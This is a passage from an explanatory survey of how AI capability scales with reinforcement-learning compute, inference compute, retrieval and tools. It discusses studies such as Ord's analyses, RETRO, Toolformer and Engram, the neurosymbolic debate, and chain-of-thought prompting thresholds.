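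The recipe affected the ceiling too. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function, larger batches and a longer limit on answers also raised it, although the last two slowed progress at first. Other choices, such as how the algorithm normalises advantages or whether some processors keep generating answers while others update the model, mainly changed the speed of progress. Khatri and colleagues warn that a method that looks better in a short run can be worse in a long one.

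The choices don't divide cleanly into those that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed. The team combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, and when they reversed one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. The arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that test, though it helped a larger one. Several of these choices may solve the same problem of unstable training, which would make any one of them unnecessary when the others are in place.

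These results give the intermediate reading of "just scaling" decent support, since developers can buy RL compute and forecast the return. But each forecast holds for one recipe, and a company that only bought more compute for a worse recipe would have reached a lower ceiling. The forecasts are also most accurate on problems like those used in training. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to 200 training steps and checked them at 350, with nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted mathematics scores well and coding and planning scores less reliably. The S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the early data almost equally well, but afterwards one run stayed closer to the line and the other flattened. Amodei's log-linear trends may therefore be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

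### How much can a model learn from a pass or a fail?

Toby Ord thinks the returns to RL compute are poor, based on charts OpenAI published for o1 and o3 that he analyses in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Across the two models, RL compute rose about 10,000-fold and the AIME score went from about 26 to 88 per cent. Letting a model reason longer achieves a similar gain with about 100 times the inference compute. Developers could increase RL compute this much because they started from almost nothing. If a tenfold rise takes RL from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute, total training compute goes up by only about a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold rise multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps before the gains that need little extra total compute ran out.

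Ord's explanation rests partly on the information argument in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He calculates that a model can learn some 30,000 times less from each token of a 10,000-token RL attempt than from each token of pretraining. For agents whose attempts run to a million tokens, he puts the ratio at around a millionth. Both figures generously assume that each attempt yields a full bit of information, which is true only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 2 per cent success rate, an attempt yields 0.14 bits on average.

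There are several objections, some of which Ord raises himself. Developers can give partial credit, so that an attempt yields more information than a pass or a fail. Bits also differ in value. Much of what a model can learn from web text is the exact wording of comments that nobody needs, while knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful. For example, R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points, although its 5.3 million attempts could have yielded at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or about 670 kilobytes. So little information could hardly have taught a model mathematics from nothing, which suggests that R1-Zero relied heavily on what its base model had already learned.

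Low information per token also doesn't explain why RL improves so slowly as compute grows. If RL were always 30,000 times less informative, it would need 30,000 times more compute to reach each point on its curve, but the curve would be just as steep on a logarithmic scale. For the curve to be shallower, the gap has to widen during training, which it probably does because answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts. Developers could reduce this effect by controlling answer length, so the slope Ord measured may partly reflect the training methods of 2025.

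Ord's more important worry is that the gains from RL may be narrow. He notes that DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Language models start with much more general knowledge, but their gains from RL do not reliably carry over to other tasks. Cheng's Qwen and Gemma models were trained on the same mathematics problems and both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Amodei's broad reading of scaling depends on RL generalising as its tasks become more varied. Cheng's training covered only mathematics and a little code, so it is not a fair test of that prediction, but the results show that success on the training tasks is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

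## Inference compute: longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

Reinforcement learning makes models write much longer answers, so part of the gain depends on using more compute each time a user asks a question. Developers can also increase this inference compute without changing the model's parameters. They can let a model write a longer chain of thought, ask it for many answers and choose one, or search step by step through partial solutions. These methods stop helping at different points, and people disagree about how much of the progress since late 2024 has come from using more inference compute.

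### Longer reasoning

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so if it must answer immediately, it has to do all its working within that amount. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each new token can build on earlier results, as when a person does long division on paper. Researchers first prompted models to do this, whereas today's reasoning models learn it in training.

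Extra compute improves accuracy only while the model still has something left to work out. In tests of 19 open models, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH levelled off below 10¹⁶ operations per question. On the 2025 AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it levelled off at much higher compute. Extra compute did not help with problems that were beyond the model's ability.

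Longer reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports an association between longer reasoning and this kind of error, and an older experiment shows one way it can happen. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues trained a model to revise its own answers, and it changed about 38 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. The training examples had contained only wrong answers to revise, so the model had never learned to leave a correct one alone. The team had to add a vote or a checker to pick the best answer from the sequence of revisions.

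### Choosing among many attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts by sampling up to 10,000 answers per problem and measuring coverage (pass@k), the share of problems with at least one correct answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. But someone still has to identify the correct answer among the samples. Over the same range, the two usual methods, a majority vote and a reward model, raised the score from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent at best.

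Voting among repeated attempts stops helping once the model's most common answer is clear. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60 per cent of the time. A vote of five attempts is right 68 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 attempts about 98 per cent. If the model gives the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, a vote of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if it is more common than any single wrong one. Voting therefore corrects random errors, but it makes the final answer wrong more often on questions where the model usually makes the same mistake.

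If a reliable checker can identify a correct answer, only one of many attempts has to be correct. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real software bugs with tests that a proper fix should pass. Brown and colleagues raised a DeepSeek coding model's score on it from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43 per cent. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more of the bugs than a single attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. These results depend on having tests before the fix is written, and new bugs often lack them.

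Coverage c often followed a regular curve in the number of samples k:

c ≈ exp(a k^b)

Here a and b are negative constants that Brown's team fitted for each model and task, so coverage approaches 100 per cent as k grows. The fit was looser than for the pretraining laws and sometimes failed. Lucky guesses probably inflated coverage in mathematics. Coverage on MATH for Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27 per cent with one sample to 57 per cent with 10,000, yet none of the Pythia models solved a single programming-contest problem with 10,000 samples. The team suspected that the models' training data contained too little code.

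Most checkers make mistakes, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains why accepting wrong answers is more serious than rejecting correct ones. If a checker rejects some correct answers, the developer can keep sampling until the checker accepts one. But suppose a model writes a correct program 1 per cent of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the tests will pass about 100 correct programs and 198 wrong ones. An accepted program therefore has only a one in three chance of being correct, and more attempts don't improve those odds.

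### Guided search

A search examines the work before the answer is complete. Snell and colleagues trained a reward model to score each step of a mathematical solution by how likely it was to lead to a correct answer. They then used a method called beam search:

1. The language model writes N possible first steps.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The search keeps the best N/M and discards the rest.
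4. The language model writes M possible next steps for each survivor, and the scoring and discarding start again.

With small budgets, this search did better than writing N complete solutions and choosing the best. As the budget rose towards 256 solutions, the advantage shrank and often reversed. The search began finding solutions that the reward model overrated, such as ones full of repetitive steps or only one or two steps long. On easy problems, more searching lowered the score, and on the hardest fifth of problems no method made much progress.

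Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched the usual approach of sampling several answers and picking one, while using a quarter of the compute. However, the researchers judged difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and did not count the compute used to generate them, so a developer would have saved less in practice.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

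The first good measurement of this trade came from a board game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small networks to play Hex with the AlphaZero method, which combines a network with a search over possible moves. A larger search makes the same network play better. Jones found that ten times the training compute allowed the search to be about 15 times smaller with no loss of strength, until there was almost no search left to cut. Over the range where the trade works, strength therefore stays constant when

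C_train^1.18 × C_test = constant

Snell and colleagues tried something similar with language models, comparing a small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train on the same text and M times as much to run. If the small model gets the same total budget, it can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The 3 is the ratio of training operations to inference operations, which are six and two per parameter per token. With M at 14 and R at 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times as much compute on each question. With R at 22, the multiple is only about 16, because heavy use makes training a small part of the larger model's total compute.

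The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and under light use, while the larger model did better on hard questions and under heavy use. But the larger model had to answer in a single attempt, and a real developer would probably let it reason for longer too.

Recent reasoning models show a broadly similar trade-off between training and inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and counted the tokens they needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The group at about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and the group at about 10²⁵ needed 111,300, which is 14 times fewer. The article reports a reduction of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which does not match its token counts. The saving in operations is probably smaller, since models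 with more training compute tend to be larger and use more operations per token. The groups also mix models from different developers and dates.

A cleaner comparison in the same article is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model had nine times the training compute. It gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

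Developers who expect to sample a model many times may want to train it differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a joint law for training and sampling to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the compute that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla needs for one. With this included, the law predicted that much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter would do best, and models that the team trained to test the prediction beat conventional ones. But the tasks were simple, and because the team measured pass@k, the recommendation assumes that a perfect checker is available.

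### Gains at very large budgets

The budgets in these experiments are small by current standards. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave frontier models millions of tokens per task. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and summarise earlier work when it became too long. The table shows the gain from raising the budget above its usual level, averaged across six models. Where the usual level is a range, the table uses the top of the range.

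| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

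The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is unsurprising, since the budget less than doubled. The tiny gain on HealthBench is more striking, because the budget there rose 625-fold. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and gains there varied widely between models. On a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

McFadyen's team counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores. Telling the model whether each answer was right increased the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points.

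The best way to use a token budget depended on the task. Splitting it among ten separate attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent, when any correct attempt counted. On FrontierMath, splitting added less than three points, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models usually got further with large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models were the first to stop improving as the budget grew.

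### What a straight line costs

Charts of these gains usually have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. The best-known examples come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1, which reported that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Ord reads the inference chart as a rise from about 20 to 80 per cent on the AIME for 100 times the compute. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase:

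score ≈ 20 + 30 log₁₀(C/C₀)

C₀ is the compute that gives a score of 20 per cent. If an answer costs 10 cents at that level, it costs a dollar at 50 per cent and ten dollars at 80 per cent. Going from 20 to 30 per cent adds about 12 cents per answer and going from 70 to 80 per cent adds about $5.36, but the two steps look the same on the chart. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warned that such charts can make brute force look like steady progress.

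Other tasks can need much more inference compute for the same improvement. In McFadyen's tests, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was only about 6 points per tenfold increase. Pretraining also has steeply diminishing returns, but a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, whereas each new answer needs its own inference compute.

### Who should get the credit?

Reasoning models combine new training with longer answers, and Ord tried to separate the effects of the two. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with "Sonnet 3.6", a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate the model's score with answers as short as Sonnet 3.6's. The gap between the two models at that length is the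 gain from training alone.

On the hardest MATH problems, this gap was only 6 percentage points. Answers up to 30 times longer added 28 points, or 82 per cent of the total improvement. The share of the improvement that came with longer answers was 63 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on a mock AIME.

Those 28 points required the training as well as the extra tokens. Nobody has shown that Sonnet 3.6 could have gained them by writing 30 times as much, and Ord himself holds that reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning productive. His split is sensible for estimating what a capability costs to run, but it overstates how much of the improvement was caused by inference compute.

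Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes the broader claim that recent progress in general depends on unsustainable spending. An agent will use more tokens on a two-day programming job than on a one-day job, just as a person would need more hours. Redwood therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not involve such a rise, though gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did. The essay uses invented data for its illustrations, so it is mainly an argument about what to measure.

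Ord accepts that cost matters relative to human labour. If agents handle tasks three times as long each year and their costs also triple, they stay as competitive with people as before. He worries that costs may be growing faster than task length. Data from the AI evaluator METR so far support Redwood's position. On tasks near the limit of each model's ability, successful attempts cost roughly 3 per cent as much as human labour, with no upward trend across successive models. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks, so the 3 per cent figure is probably too low for typical work, but that alone would not hide a rising trend.

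Redwood's argument does not overturn the Sonnet result. Both Claude models were given the same mathematics problems, so task size cannot explain the longer answers. But that result describes one early step, from a chat model to a reasoning model, and does not show that later progress needed another thirtyfold increase.

The extra cost may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27 per cent on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December, but it costs more per token, so the saving was about threefold. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would be offset in one and a half to two years. The estimate relies on benchmarks, which tend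 to overstate how well small distilled models perform in general use.

### Was o3 a new kind of system?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher than earlier models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Chollet argued that o3 was a new kind of system rather than a larger version of an old one, because GPT models had grown enormously while barely improving on his puzzles. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while an evaluator scored them, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves.

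The opposing view is that o3 was the same kind of model as o1, trained further. OpenAI's launch chart, as Ord describes it, supports this by showing both models on one training curve, which o3 extends by a further factor of ten. When used, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, a modest and regular improvement. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that long reasoning can emerge without a separate search. This makes Chollet's guess about the mechanism less likely, though it doesn't settle how o3 worked.

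Chollet had a stronger case when he said that o3 was more than an enlarged GPT-4. Its training included a kind that GPT-4 had not received, which made long reasoning useful. This is a problem for the narrow reading of "just scaling", which holds the recipe fixed. The intermediate reading fits better, because returns to inference compute are fairly regular until performance on a task plateaus. Extra tokens are also a general input that can be used on any question, although good checkers exist only for some.

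Scaling up existing training methods might eventually have produced models that use long reasoning well. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that prompting models to correct their own mistakes was largely ineffective, so they fine-tuned one model to revise answers and another to check them. They expected future models to improve at both with greater scale and training data aimed at those skills. OpenAI and DeepSeek instead made the breakthrough with reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say what greater scale would have achieved without it.

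## Retrieval and tools: ability moved outside the model's parameters

Longer reasoning helps a model draw conclusions from information it already has. It can't supply missing facts, such as who won yesterday's election, and it is a computationally inefficient way to multiply two long numbers. Developers handle such cases by connecting the model to searchable text or a program it can run. This makes the system more capable without making the model larger. Critics of the scaling hypothesis say that many of these programs are the kind of hand-written software that scaling was supposed to make unnecessary.

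### How retrieval works

Retrieval usually takes four steps:

1. Developers split a large collection of text into passages. A small neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The passages and their embeddings form an index, or datastore.
2. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into an embedding too.
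3. A search program finds the stored passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
4. The language model receives those passages along with the question and bases its answer on both.

In the simplest version, the software pastes the passages into the prompt. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's RETRO, which builds retrieval into the network instead. RETRO divides its text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it fetches similar chunks from the datastore, along with the 64 tokens that followed each of them in the original document. Extra layers let the network use this material when predicting the next chunk. Searching 2 trillion tokens took about 10 milliseconds.

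### A small model with a large library

The largest RETRO model had 7.5 billion parameters and retrieved text from a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, the varied corpus that Patel and Han also tested. Across models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger, and the benefit did not shrink as the models grew.

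Those ratios make retrieval look somewhat better than it was. DeepMind's Chinchilla soon beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and no retrieval, so Gopher was larger than its performance required. RETRO could also retrieve text it had never trained on, since by the paper's figures training covered roughly 400 billion tokens, less than a quarter of what the datastore held.

Some of that text overlapped with the tests. When a smaller RETRO model predicted Wikipedia articles, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 14.95 with a tenth of the datastore to 3.92 with all of it. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of this drop to copies of the test articles that their filters had missed. But retrieval still helped on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with anything in the datastore, so copying does not explain the whole gain.

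Retrieval helped most with facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model answered 30.4 per cent correctly from memory, while RETRO answered 45.5 per cent correctly with retrieved Wikipedia passages. On the Pile's mathematics problems, RETRO did no better than an ordinary model of about the same size, perhaps because seeing the solution to one problem rarely helps with another.

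### How a model uses a tool

With tool use, the model's output determines when a tool is called. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model's context lists each available tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model's requests have to match that list, and the harness runs them and adds the results to the context.

An influential early version was Toolformer, from Meta. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, gave a 6.7-billion-parameter model a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. They wrote a handful of example calls for each tool and had the model insert possible calls into ordinary web text. They ran every call and kept those for which

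L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's loss on the next few tokens given the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with the call but not its result. The threshold τ sets how much the result must reduce the loss. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, for example, looking up the length just before the number makes the number much easier to predict. The team then fine-tuned the model on the text with the useful calls left in, so nobody had to label where a tool was needed.

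On ASDiv, a set of school arithmetic problems, Toolformer scored 40.4 per cent, while GPT-3, with about 25 times as many parameters, scored 14.0. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning and probably lost some points by not attempting some questions. A better comparison is Toolformer with its tool calls blocked, which scored 14.8, so the calculator accounts for most of the improvement.

Wikipedia search helped less. On the TriviaQA quiz, Toolformer scored 48.8 per cent with search, only about two points more than without it and well behind GPT-3's 65.9. The search engine often returned irrelevant pages, and Toolformer could not rephrase a query or search again. When the team repeated the experiment with smaller models, most tools began to help only at around 775 million parameters.

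### The datastore as an axis of scale

A datastore can grow without any change to the model, so its size is a separate axis of scale. The 2021 experiments used the trillion-token datastore only to measure how well RETRO predicted text. For question-answering, the team used a much smaller one built from Wikipedia. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) was the first study to test datastores of that size on practical tasks. It also varied the model and the pretraining text to see how best to divide a compute budget among these and the datastore.

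Adding text to a datastore takes much less compute than training on it. An embedding network with 100 million parameters uses about 2 × 10⁸ operations to index a token. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same token takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 200 times as many. However, the model must read the retrieved passages every time it answers, so some of the compute moves from training to inference.

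### Memorising or looking up

*KARLA* (2026) cites research by Allen-Zhu and Li that puts the limit on what a model can memorise at about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model of RETRO's size could hold just under 2 gigabytes. *KARLA* also notes that recall is uneven for obscure subjects.

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, but not how many it can look up in a database. Recording F unrelated facts, each with V possible values, takes F log₂ V bits. For example, recording the birthplaces of a million people, each born in one of 1,024 towns, takes 10 million bits, or about 5 million parameters at two bits each. A model with a database only has to copy the person's name into a query, which takes no more parameters for a billion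 people than for a thousand.

In a talk with the same title, Odonnat (2026) presented experiments that match the theory. The model size needed to recall 95 per cent of the facts from memory grew in proportion to the number of facts. With a database tool, the required size stopped growing once there were enough facts. Models trained on a few facts tended to memorise them even when they had the tool. Those trained on more facts learned a general way of writing queries, which also worked on databases they had never seen. The team also fine-tuned larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on new facts. Memorising thousands of these facts lowered the models' scores on a test of common sense, while learning to use the database hardly affected the scores and took far fewer training steps.

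The theorem covers the model's parameters but not the database, which still has to grow with the number of facts. It also applies to isolated facts, while much knowledge consists of related ones. Odonnat found that these take fewer parameters to memorise, because a model can infer some from others. A model also needs some knowledge to decide what to look up, as a doctor does before consulting a reference book.

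*T1* (2025) makes a similar argument about arithmetic. It calculates that a model checking sums of numbers up to M without a tool must memorise an amount of information that grows at least as fast as M³, while a model with a checking tool need not memorise any. This probably overstates the tool's advantage, because a network that learned the short rule for addition would not need to memorise the sums.

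### Engram: a lookup table inside the model

DeepSeek's Engram is a compromise between memorising and looking up. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) started from a mixture-of-experts model, which can have many parameters without using much compute per token because each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They replaced some of the experts with a large table of learned vectors. At each position, the last two or three tokens determine which rows the model fetches, and a gate reduces the influence of any row that doesn't fit the context.

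The table is there because networks use computation to recall fixed phrases. In an example the paper takes from earlier research, a model needed six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". With a table, a model can fetch much of that information in one step.

The team kept the total number of parameters and the compute per token constant and varied the split between experts and table. The best results came from giving the table 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are idle for any given token. The team then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters, one with the table and one without, on the same 262 billion tokens. The model with the table scored 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual recall. Surprisingly, the memory table helped reasoning more than recall. Cheng, Tian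 and colleagues explain that the table frees the early layers for other work, and they found that the fifth layer of the model with the table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it.

The Engram model reached the other model's final loss after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, a modest reduction of 8 per cent. But the table can also grow with almost no extra compute. In a separate test, loss fell along a power law as the team enlarged the table to about 13 billion parameters. A table of 100 billion parameters, stored in a server's ordinary memory instead of on its AI processors, slowed the system by less than 3 per cent.

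### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions that McFadyen's team used, is a convenient test because developers often report scores on it both with and without tools. Scientific American reported that at its launch in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4 per cent without tools and 38.6 per cent when it could run code and search the web. A version called Grok 4 Heavy reached 44.4 per cent, but it used several agents at once, so at least part of the further gain came from extra inference compute.

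Newer models score higher, but the 13-point gap shows how much tools can raise a model's score without changing its parameters. It does not show which tool helped. Running code could help with a calculation, while a search might supply a missing fact or a discussion of the exam question itself.

Tools can make a model's answers more accurate without improving its reasoning. Megagon Labs summarises a 2026 study in which tools such as code interpreters raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points. But when judges compared the reasoning behind the answers, models without tools won up to 41.5 per cent more often. Models with tools tended to rely on a program's output without justifying the answer. This matters much more to someone who needs a proof or an explanation than to someone who only needs a correct number.

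### Did symbolic AI come back?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus regards these gains as evidence against the scaling hypothesis. He has advocated for decades "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025), he points out that when a model such as OpenAI's o3 calls a Python interpreter, a purely symbolic program does part of the computation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2018 that recent progress came from data and not from "people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that OpenAI did just that, "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". He cites the Grok 4 results as proof that tools help where further scaling brings diminishing returns. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes a more academic case against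 the claim that scaling is all AI needs.

Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* inspired much of the case for scaling, still thinks that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", as quoted in Scientific American. But a defender of scaling can also accept the tools and deny that they are the kind of element Sutton means. On this view, people built the Python interpreter, though not to answer exam questions, and the model learned when to call it and what code to write. Toolformer supports this reply, because its model learned from its own prediction errors where calls were useful, although people still chose the five tools and wrote the first examples. Developers now also train tool use in RL environments, which raises the separate question of how much human design those environments contain.

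Both positions are easier to judge when applied to particular tools.

A calculator fits Marcus's description well because its rules are symbolic, people wrote them, and it does work that a network would do less reliably. It is also about as general as a tool can be, and it existed long before language models. So it counts against Hinton's remark but is compatible with Amodei's broad reading of scaling, which favours general inputs.

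Web search is a weaker example for Marcus. Modern search relies partly on neural networks, as RETRO's did. It also gives the model mostly human-written text, which is closer to extra data than to a set of rules. Toolformer's question-answering tool was itself a language model, so a tool need not be symbolic.

A proof checker is entirely symbolic. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and no amount of pretraining gives a network's own judgement the same guarantee. Marcus counts DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a network with formal proof, among the successes of neurosymbolic AI, and he seems right. The same checker works for theorems in very different areas of mathematics, but it does not find the proofs, so the network still has to learn what to try.

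The defender's reply fails for a harness that someone writes for a single benchmark. If a developer works out how to solve a type of puzzle and writes code that leads the model through each stage, some of the ability belongs to the developer. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2026) describes a system from Tufts University that comes close to this. The system joined a neural network to a symbolic planner and succeeded on 95 per cent of attempts at a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 34 per cent for the best purely neural model. It also solved 78 per cent of four-block puzzles, which the neural models could not complete. Marcus acknowledges that the system was purpose-built and says he would prefer a general one.

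The Tower of Hanoi also has a more general solution. Researchers at Apple found that reasoning models failed on larger versions of the puzzle when they could not use code. Marcus notes that another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 write and run programs. The interpreter was symbolic, but the model wrote the algorithm, presumably drawing on what it learned in training.

Marcus is therefore right that symbolic programs now do important work in leading AI systems, which counts against anyone who said that neural networks alone would do everything. His claim that developers built the capacity in "rather than learning it" is only half right, because the models learn to use the programs. The Grok 4 chart is also weak evidence that scaling has stalled, since by his own account the units on its horizontal axis were unclear. By May 2026, the disagreement was more about who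 had predicted these systems than about which systems work, and Marcus wrote that month that he saw the laboratories' use of harnesses and symbolic tools as vindication, not as a failure.

### What the parameter count leaves out

In the experiments of 2020, a model stored all its knowledge in its parameters and used nearly all of them to process every token. The parameter count therefore measured both how much the model could store and how much computation it used. Engram separates these two quantities with a model that has 26.7 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion on each token. The N in the 6ND rule is then 3.8 billion, while the total is a better guide to how much the model can store.

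External knowledge makes the parameter count even less informative. RETRO's 7.5 billion parameters would fit on a laptop's drive, but its full datastore took up 93 terabytes. Toolformer's 6.7 billion parameters exclude its 600-million-parameter translator and its question-answering model. For a system with web search, the external store is most of the public internet, which changes every day without any training.

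Borgeaud and colleagues enlarged the datastore of a trained RETRO model from 4 billion tokens to over 1.7 trillion, and the model's loss fell sharply although all three inputs to the scaling laws stayed the same. A fair comparison between two such systems therefore has to include what each could look up, which programs it could run, and how large its model was.

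## Techniques that work only in large models

A model's size can also determine whether a technique works. Most of Toolformer's tools, for example, began to help only at around 775 million parameters. In the first tests of chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning, both seemed to need models about a hundred times larger. Such gains are hard to credit to scale alone or to a new idea alone, because the techniques did not help in smaller models.

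### Two early thresholds

In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out the steps for eight simple arithmetic problems and placed them before each new question. They compared this with a prompt that gave only the answers, and did not train the models any further. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, in per cent:

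| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only in models with around 100 billion parameters. This roughly held for GPT-3 and LaMDA, but the method already tripled PaLM's score on the GSM8K maths problems at 62 billion. The threshold also depended on the task. On a test of whether a sentence about sport was plausible, the method raised even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 55.1 to 75.2 per cent.

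The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often didn't reach a final answer that the researchers could extract. The team also read 45 mistakes made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In 20, the model misunderstood the question, and in 18 it left out a step. The largest PaLM got many of these problems right.

Extra tokens alone did not help. When prompted to write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, the largest LaMDA scored 6.4 per cent, no better than with the ordinary prompt. It also did no better when it gave its reasoning after the answer. To improve, the model had to write useful steps before it answered, which small models could not do reliably.

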